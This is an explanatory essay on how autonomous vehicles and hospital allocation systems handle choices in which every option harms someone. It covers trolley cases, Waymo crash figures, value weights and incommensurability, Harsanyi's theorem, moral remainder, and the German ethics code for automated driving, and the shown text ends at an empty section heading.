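# How autonomous vehicles and medical systems should choose when every option harms someone

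## What an unavoidable-harm decision is and how often one arises

Some decisions leave no harmless option, and automated systems now make or shape a number of them. A self-driving car may not have enough road left to stop. A hospital may have fewer ventilators or donor organs than patients who need them. In 1967, long before software had to handle such choices, the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway trolley who can steer away from five people only by steering towards one. Her example gave rise to the trolley problem, which still frames much of the public argument about self-driving cars. Hospitals use triage, which means deciding whom to treat first, or at all, when staff cannot treat everyone.

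Suppose a self-driving car is travelling along a two-way city street at 50 km/h when a cyclist pulls out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. If the car brakes in its lane, it will still be going about 32 km/h when it reaches the cyclist (assuming half a second before the brakes engage, then firm braking at 7 m/s²). If it swerves over the centre line, it will miss the cyclist but may hit an oncoming motorcyclist.

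A hospital ward has one free ventilator and three patients in respiratory failure. One has waited longest, another has the best chance of surviving with treatment, and the third will die soonest without it. Staff expect that the two patients who don't get the ventilator will probably die.

Each of these is an *unavoidable-harm decision*, a choice in which every option harms someone or exposes someone to serious risk. The ward also faces a *tragic choice*, in which even the best option leaves a serious moral claim unmet. Two people with a strong claim to the ventilator will not get it. Many unavoidable-harm decisions are not tragic. If a car can avoid hitting a cyclist only by braking hard enough to bruise its passenger, someone is harmed either way, but few people would say that the bruise leaves a serious moral claim unmet.

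People settle such choices by ranking values or by pricing them. A *value priority* ranks one value over another, for instance saving the most lives over treating people equally. A *value weight* is a number that says how much one value counts against another in a calculation. Weights belong to an *objective function*, the formula that an optimising system tries to make as large or as small as possible. A very simple one for the car would add up the risk to each person, with risk meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity:

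total cost = Σ (weight × probability of harm × severity)

Suppose that braking gives the cyclist a 20% chance of serious injury, and swerving gives the motorcyclist a 15% chance of an equally serious one. With equal weights, the formula favours swerving. A designer who thinks it worse to endanger someone who was safe might weight the motorcyclist's risk at 1.5, which raises 15 to 22.5, so the formula favours braking. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also favours braking but uses a rule instead of weights. The rule is that a car should not swerve unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. Lawlor defends it even for readers who would divert the trolley, arguing that road users have different moral and legal responsibilities.

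### How the road differs from the ward

In a self-driving car, software called a *trajectory planner* compares possible paths and selects one. It repeats this comparison many times a second, and no person can step in. Hölzer (2025) argues in *Enter Technico* that even in cars that still require a human ready to take over, asking them to do so moments before a collision serves no meaningful purpose.

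Medical software mostly ranks or advises. An *allocation score* is a number used to rank patients for a scarce treatment, and clinicians have hours, often longer, to act on the ranking. A language model asked about the three patients only gives advice, which a doctor can ignore. These differences matter for design because someone can still catch a bad ranking or bad advice in time, but not a vehicle's bad path.

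The two sectors also differ in what is known about the people at risk. Hospital staff know the patients' names, diagnoses and relatives. A vehicle's planning software has only probabilities about strangers, and Hölzer notes that current systems cannot reliably detect age or gender and sometimes miscount people. A hospital can therefore at least use a rule that prefers the patient with the best prognosis, but a car lacks the information to apply an equivalent rule.

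Unavoidable-harm decisions arise much more often in some settings than in others. Ventilators run short in a surge, such as a pandemic, but donor organs are always scarce, so transplant services apply their rules every day and can check the results across many cases. A rule for emergency swerves might be used only a handful of times in a fleet's life, so its designers have to test it in simulation, and some people in the industry doubt that it is needed.

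### Whether crash dilemmas are real

Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports that David Twohig, who used to work for Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, considers the crash dilemma a myth because a self-driving car should in theory never reach a point where it cannot prevent the accident. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) reports a similar view from engineers in Alphabet's X division, who held that if a car faces a trolley problem, somebody has already made a mistake. One of them, Andrew Chatham, said that nothing close to a trolley problem had come up in millions of automated miles.

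Waymo's own research gives some reason to doubt the strong version of this claim. The company reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who set off the crash, but 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond, so some crashes remain when someone else makes the mistake. An unavoidable crash is a dilemma only if the car has at least two paths open, with different people at risk on each. Such cases are easy to describe. Keeling (2019), *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, repeats an example from the earlier literature in which a bus on a two-lane bridge swerves into the car's lane and braking still ends in a collision. The paper rejects four arguments for ignoring such cases, including one labelled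 "Not Going to Happen". *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* describes the assumption that such situations will arise as the dominant view in the debate.

Some sceptics worry mainly about the effects of discussing these cases. World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) warns that people overestimate vivid risks and neglect ordinary ones, so a focus on trolley collisions could delay cars that are reliably safer than human drivers. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, puts ordinary road deaths in the United States at an average of about 115 a day. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* calls it disingenuous to treat these cases as extremely rare or non-existent, and suggests that companies keep quiet because openness about crash ethics would be a public-relations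 nightmare. Either side may be right about consequences and motives, but neither argument is evidence of how often the cases occur.

Rarity also does little to remove the need for a rule, because a planner returns a path in every situation, including those nobody designed for. If its designers wrote no rule for the cyclist and the motorcyclist, the choice depends on whatever else is in the objective function, perhaps a term for passenger comfort.

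Roff (2018) raises a more technical objection in *The folly of trolleys*. The trolley driver makes one choice and knows the outcome of each option. Roff expects a self-driving car to work instead on something like a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting without a full view of one's surroundings. The system maintains a probability distribution, called a belief, over the possible states of the road. After each action, it receives new sensor readings and a reward signal, and updates the belief. Its policy maps beliefs to actions to maximize total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Such a system makes a long series of small choices, and it cannot learn the right answer to a dilemma by practising unless someone has already specified what "right" is. Roff concludes that the ethics lies in the objectives and value functions that engineers choose.

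That seems correct, but the decision about the cyclist still has to be made, only earlier. It also widens the subject, because the same functions govern every minute of ordinary driving. A car that passes between a cyclist and a truck must leave its spare half-metre on one side or the other. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) grants that trolley cases are useful for stress-testing ethical theories, but argues that vehicles must constantly assess dangerous actions, and that how they distribute the risks of driving to other road users is an ethical matter. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of the driving-software company Mobileye, told Berk in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (2024) that the trade-off between safety and speed affects 99% of the moral questions around these cars. The trade-off arises even with small animals.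 A Waymo product director told Berk that the company's software recognises that braking or taking evasive action for some objects can be dangerous, which amounts to a judgement about a chipmunk's life and the risk to people nearby.

### What the crash figures leave open

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. On its safety page Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, adjusted for where in each city the cars drive:

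| Crashes involving | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| An injury, in a crash with a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| An injury, in a crash with a cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| An injury, in a crash with a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

These differences imply that the cars were in about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and in about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had a little over 1,000. In an outside check, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). IIHS could not check other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

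The two camps disagree partly because they define a dilemma differently. If a dilemma means that someone gets hurt whatever the car does, dilemmas are at most about as frequent as injury crashes, which occur roughly once every 1.5 million miles, and many of those crashes will have involved no choice between victims. Twohig and the X engineers use this definition. If the term also covers choices that expose someone to serious risk, crash databases cannot show how often such choices arise, because most end without a collision. The broader definition is the useful one for designers because it includes the situations that the planner handles routinely.

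Who gets hurt could change even if the total number of injuries falls. Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, warns that a system tuned to minimise crashes might shift danger from people inside cars to pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's breakdown is somewhat reassuring, since injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have fallen at least as much as injury crashes in general. Front-to-rear collisions between vehicles showed the smallest significant improvement, falling 48%, and now make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

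The reassurance only goes so far. Waymo counts each crash once, by its worst injury, because the federal reports behind the figures do not record how many people were hurt at each level. A crash that injures a passenger and two pedestrians therefore looks the same as one that injures a passenger alone. The page gives no data on fault, and says that the fleet has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, so if a swerve forced another driver into a wall it would not appear. (Police data on human drivers have the same gap.)

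*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger, which makes its injury figures harder to interpret. Waymo answers that its count includes injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its car, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is aboard, have fallen by a similar amount. That is a good reply to the suspicion that empty seats explain the whole improvement. But it leaves out how the remaining injuries divide between riders and everyone else, and on an empty trip any injury must fall on someone outside the car.

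### Preventing the dilemma

The remark that somebody has already made a mistake is better treated as a duty to prevent these situations than as a reason to stop thinking about them. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2015) wrote that in many cases the prudent strategy is to drive carefully enough that such scenarios do not arise, or do less harm if they do. Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) goes further and asks why anyone should decide whose death is acceptable instead of creating a future in which no one dies on the road.

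Whether a car can avoid harm depends largely on its speed. At 50 km/h the car in the opening case needs about 21 metres to stop. At 30 km/h it needs about 9, so it can stop before reaching the cyclist 15 metres away, without swerving or choosing whom to harm. Better sensing also gives the car more distance to stop, because it can detect the front wheel before the rider appears. One of Mobileye's five driving rules is to be cautious where visibility is limited, and Shalev-Shwartz told Berk that no accidents happened in company simulations when every driver followed all five. Real streets will not meet that condition for decades, because automated cars will share them with human drivers. Designers can also narrow the *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a vehicle is approved to drive itself.

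Hospitals prevent these dilemmas mainly by storing extra ventilators, training staff to run them, and making agreements to transfer patients. If two of the three patients can travel safely to other hospitals in time, the ward no longer has to choose between them. But transfers are risky for unstable patients, and they don't help when hospitals across the region are full. Organ shortages are harder to prevent because nobody can keep a reserve of livers. More donation and less organ failure shorten the waiting list but don't eliminate it.

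Robotaxi fleets need spare capacity too. Slotkin describes a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 that left traffic signals dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation. The requests came in faster than the staff could clear them, and cars sat stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on. None of them crashed, but other drivers had to go around them.

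Prevention also involves value judgments, though much less harsh ones. Slower cars lengthen everyone's journey, and money spent on a spare ventilator could have treated a patient this year. Where prevention is neglected, the same hard choices tend to recur. If a planner's logs repeatedly show last-second choices on the same street, the cars are probably driving too fast for what their sensors can detect there. A hospital that rations ventilators every winter should review its capacity before it refines how it scores patients.

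When harm cannot be prevented, designers first need to understand why better predictions and a better optimiser will not settle the choice. They then remove the options that law and rights forbid (Germany's ethics code for automated driving, for example, rules out choosing between people by age or sex) before picking a rule for sharing the harm among the people still at risk. The rule needs value weights from a source the designers can defend. Next, they check what relevant information the system cannot sense or has not been given. Last, somebody has to decide who makes the final choice and who answers to the people it harms.

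## Why predictions and optimisation do not settle the choice

Suppose the ward with one free ventilator now has an excellent prediction model. For each of the three patients, it estimates the chance of surviving with the ventilator, the chance of surviving without it, and the years of life the patient can expect after surviving. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

| Patient | Survival with ventilator | Survival without it | Years of life if the patient survives | Gain in survival | Life-years gained |
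|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 40 | 0.3 | 12 |

The gain in survival is the difference between the two survival columns, and multiplying it by the years of life gives the life-years gained. If the ventilator should go to whoever is most likely to survive on it, A gets it. If the aim is to maximise the number of survivors among the three, B gets it, because the expected number is then 1.2, compared with 1.0 if A or C gets it. If the aim is to gain the most years of life, C gets it.

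Giving the ventilator to the patient in greatest need doesn't settle the matter either. Herlitz (2016) argues in *Indeterminacy and the principle of need* that need depends on both how far someone falls short of good health and how much they can benefit from treatment. C is worst off without the ventilator, but it would raise B's chance of survival the most.

### What better predictions can do

Better predictions do help. If a model could predict exactly who would live and who would die, the ventilator would matter only for patients who would live with it and die without it. If ventilation never kills anyone who would have survived without it, A has a 30% chance of being such a patient, B 50% and C 30%. If the three cases are independent, there is a 70% chance that at most one patient needs the ventilator to live, and in that case the choice is easy.

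In the other 30% of cases, at least two patients will live if they get the ventilator and die if they don't. Staff with perfect foresight would know which patients these are, but they would still have to choose between, say, eight years for B and forty for C. If a project team orders a more accurate model every time someone complains about who gets treated, it has probably overlooked these cases.

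The claim that an algorithm cannot settle such a choice can mean two things. The *weak claim* is that optimisation needs value inputs that it cannot supply. The *strong claim* is that no correct value weights exist. Designers should look for the correct weights if only the weak claim is true, but if the strong claim is also true, they have to choose some weights and defend that choice without being able to call them correct.

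### The weak claim

A designer who cares about both survival and length of life could combine them in one objective function:

score = gain in survival + w × life-years gained

Here w is the value of one life-year relative to one life saved. Patient B scores 0.5 + 4w and patient C scores 0.3 + 12w, so C scores higher when w is above 0.025 and B when it is below. At exactly 0.025, forty life-years count as much as one life saved. An optimiser can find the highest-scoring patient for any w almost instantly, but the patients' records do not contain w. To choose w by optimising, the system would need another objective function, which would need weights of its own.

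A system can learn the weight w from data. It could fit w to ten thousand past decisions by intensive-care doctors, or to a public survey. This is a good way to get a number, but the values then come from the doctors or the respondents, along with any prejudices they have. The weak claim is only that values do not come out of the optimisation itself, so it is compatible with learning w this way.

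Choosing the shape of the formula also takes judgment. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that a difference in measurable features need not match the difference in value. For example, a person's tenth car adds far less value than the first. So saving C, who has twice as many years ahead as A, may not do twice as much good. If later years count for sufficiently less than earlier ones, B moves ahead of C even under a rule that considers length of life.

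Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, note that in normal driving a vehicle can usually satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once. When it can't, general design principles such as transparency and accountability don't determine how to distribute the safety available. Human experts have to decide beforehand which facts matter ethically, such as whether a pedestrian is a child.

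Some designers hope to avoid weights by using a Pareto filter, which removes an option if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on one or more. If the criteria are the gain in survival and the life-years gained, C matches A on survival and beats it on life-years, so the filter removes A without using weights. But someone still has to choose the criteria. If the list also includes the chance of surviving on the ventilator, A stays in, because its 0.9 is the highest. With either list, the filter does not choose between B and C.

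Lexical ordering ranks the values and uses a lower one only to break ties on a higher one. B gets the ventilator if survival gain ranks first, and C gets it if life-years rank first. The method uses no numerical weights, but the order is itself a very strict value priority. Suppose C's gain in survival rose from 0.3 to 0.49. C would then stand to gain 19.6 life-years against B's 4, but if survival gain ranked first, B would still get the ventilator because 0.5 is more than 0.49.

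A designer can soften this by treating small differences as ties, for example any two gains within 0.05 of each other. The width of that band then largely determines how much survival gain can be given up for more life-years, as a weight would, and it can also make the ranking circular. Take three new patients with survival gains of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42, who would gain 4, 6 and 8 life-years. The 0.46 patient ranks above the 0.50 patient on the life-years tie-break, and the 0.42 patient ranks above the 0.46 patient in the same way. But the 0.50 patient ranks above the 0.42 patient because their survival gains differ by 0.08, so whichever patient gets the ventilator, the rule ranks another one higher.

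The weak claim holds wherever choosing between the options means trading off things that matter. It doesn't apply when one option is at least as good as the others on every value anyone would consider relevant, as in many everyday decisions.

### The strong claim

Values are *incommensurable* when no common scale measures them. Philosophers also call two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The standard example comes from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, and concerns someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains, neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. For the ventilator it goes as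 follows:

1. Giving the ventilator to B is neither better nor worse than giving it to C.
2. Call C+ a patient exactly like C who would live one week longer after surviving. Saving C+ is better than saving C.
3. Saving C+ is not better than saving B.
4. If saving B and saving C were equally good, anything better than saving C would also be better than saving B.
5. By steps 2 and 4, saving C+ would then be better than saving B, which contradicts step 3. So saving B and saving C are not equally good, and by step 1 neither is better.

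*Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* (Herlitz, 2023) makes the same argument about a whole health budget. One plan yields 30,000 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs, years of life multiplied by a health score between 0 and 1) and scores 0.5 for meeting severe needs. Another yields 20,000 and scores 0.7. If the plans were exactly equal, adding one QALY to either would make it the better plan, but someone who can't say which is better is unlikely to find that one QALY decides it. Herlitz also expects such cases to be common, because once planners have rejected the bad options, the best ones tend to be hard to compare.

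Most of the dispute is about steps 1 and 3. One reply is that a correct ranking exists and people just don't know it. The example assumes that every fact about the patients is known, so the ignorance would have to be about morality. The philosopher John Broome defends another reply, that "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is. On this view, some comparisons are borderline, and it is neither true nor false that saving C+ is better than saving B.

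In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) accepts the argument but denies that such options are beyond comparison. She proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equally good. Her main support for it is the chaining argument. In her example, a series of sculptors starts with Michelangelo, and each is slightly less creative than the one before, until the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is therefore comparable with Mozart. Chang holds that a small difference of one kind cannot make two things incomparable if they were comparable before, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too.

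Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chaining argument resembles the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap one at a time. If "comparable with" is a vague term, a series of small steps that each look harmless can lead to a false conclusion. This seems a serious problem for the chaining argument, though it does not affect the small-improvement argument.

The choice between these theories matters less to a designer than to a philosopher. If the options are vague or on a par, no exact weight is uniquely correct, but that doesn't make every weight acceptable. A weight of 1 would count one extra year of life as much as a life saved, which almost nobody would accept. Suppose reasonable people would accept anything from 20 to 80 life-years as the equivalent of one life saved. The choice between giving the ventilator to B and giving it to C switches at 40, well inside that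 range, so both choices are defensible. If C's chance of surviving on the ventilator fell to 0.1, C would gain only 4 life-years, the same as B, and B would be the better choice at every weight. The strong claim is therefore plausible for cases like the original table, but not for cases like this revised one.

Software has trouble representing the difference because any two allocation scores are either equal or one is higher. Laitinen and Sahlgren note that parity works differently: C can be on a par with B, and B on a par with C+, even though C+ is better than C. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that agents that optimise several objectives at once also have this problem, as they are structurally unable to identify incommensurability. The Pareto filter, for example, keeps both B and C, but it would also keep both if B could expect to live only one more day after surviving,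 when hardly anyone would find the choice difficult.

Philosophers disagree about what to do when a choice really is hard. The economist Amartya Sen holds that any option is justified if no alternative is better. Chang thinks people can create a reason for an option by committing themselves to it. Whether a machine could do so is a separate dispute. Herlitz adapts Chang's idea to public decisions, arguing that a society should first use the values at stake to rule out the clearly worse allocations. It should then choose among the rest based on a commitment, such as solidarity with the weak, that it has made knowingly through democratic institutions.

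### Harsanyi's case for adding up

The best-known argument on the other side is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out its two assumptions in terms of what is good for people. One is that both each person's good and the overall moral ranking obey expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. This requires that:

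- any two prospects are comparable, so that one is at least as good as the other (completeness)
- if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z (transitivity)
- mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others does not change which is better (independence)
- no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity)

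The other assumption is a Pareto principle. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

These imply that the moral ranking is a sum. Take two people, Ann and Bob. Score each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, and score "both get their worst" 0 and "both get their best" 1 on the moral scale. Let *x* be the moral value of Ann getting something worth *a* to her while Bob gets something worth *s* to him.

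In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether two people both get their middling outcomes or both get their worst. In another, the toss decides which of them gets the middling outcome while the other gets the worst. Each person's chances are the same in both lotteries, so by the Pareto principle the lotteries are equally good.

The first lottery is worth 0.5x. To value the second, note that for Ann the middling outcome is exactly as good as a chance *a* of the best one. Let W be the moral value of Ann getting her best while Bob gets his worst, and V the value of the reverse. Then the two possible results of the second lottery are worth *a*W and *s*V, and the lottery as a whole is worth half their sum. Setting the two lotteries equal gives

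x = *a*W + *s*V

The same reasoning extends to any number of people. Mongin (1994) calls the result one of the most fascinating in early social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's interests into one ranking.

Someone has to set the value weights, W and V, by judging how good it is for one person to do as well as possible while the other does as badly as possible. The theorem therefore supports the weak claim, because it shows that the ranking must be a weighted sum but does not determine the weights. A further principle of impartiality, under which swapping Ann's and Bob's levels of well-being makes no moral difference, puts everyone on the same scale with equal weight. But that principle makes sense only if well-being can be compared between people.

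Even then, as Sen objected, the sum need not be a sum of well-being. Suppose two people could each have 5 units of well-being, or one could have 10 and the other none. Total well-being is the same either way, but if utility is the square root of well-being, total utility is about 4.5 for the equal split and 3.2 for the unequal one. The theorem is compatible with either measure, so it doesn't show whether the worse off should get extra weight. In a reply on behalf of utilitarianism, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) add the assumption that a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem's sum is then a weighted version of the utilitarian one.

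The theorem counts against the strong claim only because it assumes completeness, which says that any two prospects are comparable as better, worse or equal. Completeness rules out incommensurable options, but the theorem can't be evidence for its own assumption. It therefore gives no reason to reject step 3 of the small-improvement argument to a reader who finds that step more convincing than completeness. The staff must pick someone, but this doesn't establish completeness either, because it doesn't show that one choice was better or that the options were exactly equal.

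Independence is also open to doubt. Suppose two patients with identical prospects need the same ventilator, and giving it to either would be equally good. Independence then implies that tossing a coin is as good as choosing one of them outright, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

### Whether implied weights justify anything

Defenders of weights argue that anyone who chooses consistently has weights, even a hospital that refuses to put a number on a year of life. If the hospital always gives the ventilator to patients like B over patients like C, it acts as if forty life-years count for less than one life saved. Harsanyi similarly argued that people who accept the theorem's premises must act as if they were comparing different people's well-being.

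As a description, this is right and often useful. One choice only sets a limit on the weight, but a long series of choices can narrow it down. Implied weights can also show that something is missing from the official list of values. No weight of zero or more makes the formula above favour A, so a hospital that picks A must care about something else, perhaps not using the ventilator on someone who will probably die anyway.

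A choice isn't justified just because it implies weights for different outcomes. A hospital that consistently favoured one ethnic group would have implied weights too. Telling C's family that forty life-years counted for less than a life only restates that C lost. Herlitz (2025) argues in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability* that when some options are incommensurable, many complete rankings agree on all the clear cases but contradict each other on the hard ones. Adopting one of these rankings because the software needs a complete ranking gives the losing patients no reason that concerns them.

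Consistency still has practical value, as the same paper shows. Suppose y is incommensurable with both x and x+, and x+ is the same treatment as x but $10 cheaper. One official picks x over y, and another picks y over x+. Each choice is defensible alone, but together they cost $10 more than buying x+ and y. Repeated a thousand times, this pattern wastes $10,000 that could have paid for other care. Herlitz calls this value leakage. It gives hospitals a good reason to agree on one weight even if they accept the strong claim. They could defend that weight without believing that a slightly different one would have been a mistake, just as people can defend a speed limit of 50 km/h without thinking 48 would have been wrong.

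Implied weights are most useful for checking a system before anyone relies on it. The designers can calculate how many life-years the formula treats as equal to one life and ask the hospital's board to approve that number. The formula isn't ready to use if nobody will take responsibility for that figure.

### Hedging between moral views

Someone unsure which value matters most might try to avoid choosing between values by giving each moral view a probability. They would multiply that probability by each option's score under that view, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the highest total. A hospital that is 60% confident it should maximise the number of survivors and 40% confident it should maximise life-years would weight the scores under those views by 0.6 and 0.4.

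The two views use different units, so the hospital needs a common scale. It could give each view's best patient a 1 and its worst a 0. With a 60% weight on the survivors view and 40% on the life-years view, B then scores 0.6 and C scores 0.4. The hospital could instead score each patient as a share of the best patient's gain under each view. B then gets 1 on the survivors view and 0.33 on the life-years view, while C gets 0.6 and 1. With the same weights, C narrowly wins, by 0.76 to 0.73.

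Neither scale is obviously wrong. Hedging is still worthwhile because it stops a view the hospital thinks is only slightly more likely to be right from deciding every case. But the probabilities and the scale are value inputs, like w, so the weak claim applies to them too.

### What the hospital still owes

Suppose the staff choose B and can defend the choice. *Moral remainder* is what they still owe the people harmed, such as an explanation, an apology or compensation. The British philosopher Bernard Williams greatly influenced the modern debate about it by arguing in "Ethical Consistency" (1965) that an obligation remains when a stronger one overrides it, and that regret is a fitting response. Ruth Barcan Marcus, an American logician, argued in 1980 that moral dilemmas are real and that guilt can be appropriate in them, according to the summary on PhilArchive. Greenspan (1983) illustrates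 Marcus's view with a doctor who ought to save each of two equally needy patients but cannot save both.

This seems to lead to a contradiction. If the doctor ought to save the first patient and ought to save the second, it seems to follow that the doctor ought to save both. But "ought" implies "can", and saving both is impossible. Williams rejected the step that joins two obligations into one. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, finds this too crude and would keep the step for obligations that a person can fulfil together. Marcus argued that a moral code is consistent if people can obey all of it in some possible world, which in this case could be one with two ventilators.

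Many of the major moral theorists reject such dilemmas outright. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) lists Kant, Mill, Sidgwick and Ross among them. Mill held that there must be a single ultimate standard, because several would sometimes conflict and need an umpire. A utilitarian can add that if the staff have fully counted C's interests and B still comes out ahead, C has no remaining claim. Regret may make doctors more careful, which is a reason to encourage it, but that doesn't show that anyone owes C anything. Fives (2024) similarly argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

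Sayre-McCord offers designers a useful middle position, on which people can owe an apology or compensation without having done wrong, for instance because they disappointed a legitimate expectation. Adam Smith similarly used the word "piacular" for acts that call for atonement although the person is not guilty. On Sayre-McCord's view, a hospital can owe C's family an honest explanation even if choosing B was entirely right. Many utilitarians could support the same practice because explanations preserve trust and expose mistakes.

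Remainders are weak evidence for incommensurability, though they are sometimes cited as evidence for it. The philosopher James Griffin argued that regret often comes from losing something irreplaceable, which can happen even when the options are fully comparable. If two patients had identical figures on every measure, no one would need to trade one value against another, but the family of the patient who lost would still deserve an explanation. So even a hospital that found the correct weights would owe something to the patients it turned away. A system that stores only the winning score makes this obligation harder to meet, because staff can't explain a decision without a record of who else was waiting and what counted against them.

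### Tragic choices as a public problem

In *The Costs of Tragedy*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2000) distinguishes two questions that people often confuse. The "obvious question" is what to do, and the "tragic question" is whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. She argues that the tragic question is worth facing where it applies, because it gets people thinking about how to design a society in which such choices arise less often. An optimiser addresses only the obvious question, such as which patient should get a ward's only ventilator, and not why the ward has only one.

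Nussbaum's test is stricter than the earlier definition of a tragic choice, which requires only an unmet claim. Sayre-McCord says that when several people are equally needy and none has a special claim, it is not always wrong to leave one without help. By that standard, the doctors on the ward may have done nothing wrong, but officials who knowingly let ventilator stocks run down acted wrongly.

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt examined how societies handle such losses in *Tragic Choices* (1978). They separated deciding how much of a scarce good to provide from deciding who gets it. Societies may leave the choice of recipients to a market, an accountable public body, a lottery or custom. Each method conflicts with some value people hold. Markets favour the rich, a public body has to say openly whose claim counts for less, and a lottery ignores differences that seem to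 matter. Calabresi and Bobbitt thought that societies therefore tend to move from one method to another as the drawbacks of the current one become visible.

In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which kidney patients would get the few available dialysis machines, partly by judging their worth to the community. It drew heavy criticism when the public learned of it. In 1972, the US Congress extended public insurance to almost everyone with kidney failure. This largely ended the selection of patients for dialysis, but the coverage soon cost far more than first estimated.

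Calabresi and Bobbitt also discussed jury-like bodies, which decide cases without giving reasons, so society does not have to state its priorities. An allocation score makes those priorities explicit. If a hospital replaces its committee with the formula above, anyone who can read the formula can work out how many years of a patient's life the hospital treats as equal to one life saved.

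## Removing the options that law and rights forbid

A *hard constraint* is a rule that removes an option however well it scores otherwise. Designers apply hard constraints first, so the optimiser compares only the options that remain. Giving a forbidden outcome a very large weight doesn't have the same effect, because other harms can still outweigh it. Suppose a planner treats one serious injury as equal to €1 million of damage. The car can scrape along a row of parked cars, causing €50,000 of damage, or squeeze past them with a 4% chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian. The planner counts that risk as €40,000 of damage, so it chooses to squeeze past. A constraint against endangering people to save property would have removed that option before the comparison.

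Some constraints forbid a reason for choosing rather than an option. Under a ban on choosing by age, the car in the opening example may still brake towards the cyclist or swerve towards the motorcyclist, as long as neither rider's age affects the choice.

### The German ethics code for driving

The best-known constraints for self-driving cars are in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a German report with 20 rules and a commentary. The transport minister appointed the 14 members of the commission that wrote it, who included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Rules 7, 8 and 9 deal with harm that the car can no longer avoid.

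Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The commission knew that this can give the wrong result, for example if the property is a road tanker, but kept the rule because engineers can implement it and it should reduce accidents the most in most cases. The rule applies only once a hazard is unavoidable. Without that limit it would be unworkable, because every car journey puts people at a small risk for the sake of convenience.

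Rule 8 covers choices between one human life and another. The Ethics Commission held that these depend on the situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people in it, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. It relied on a distinction in German criminal law between acting unlawfully and being culpable. In 1951 the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a full passenger train and onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel argued that the official was not culpable. A court can reach that verdict afterwards, knowing what the official saw and how little time there was. A programmer who writes the same choice into a hundred thousand cars does so months ahead and without that pressure, so can't expect to be excused on the same grounds.

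In practice, Rule 8 limits what designers may claim about their software, without specifying how a car should act. Designers can say that the software behaves acceptably in such cases, but not that its choice is the right one. The commission also wanted an independent public agency to study these accidents and share the lessons.

Rule 9 bans any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also bans offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Finally, it bars people who help create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who have no part in it. That would presumably stop a car from mounting the pavement and hitting a pedestrian to save its passengers.

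### Reducing injuries without offsetting victims

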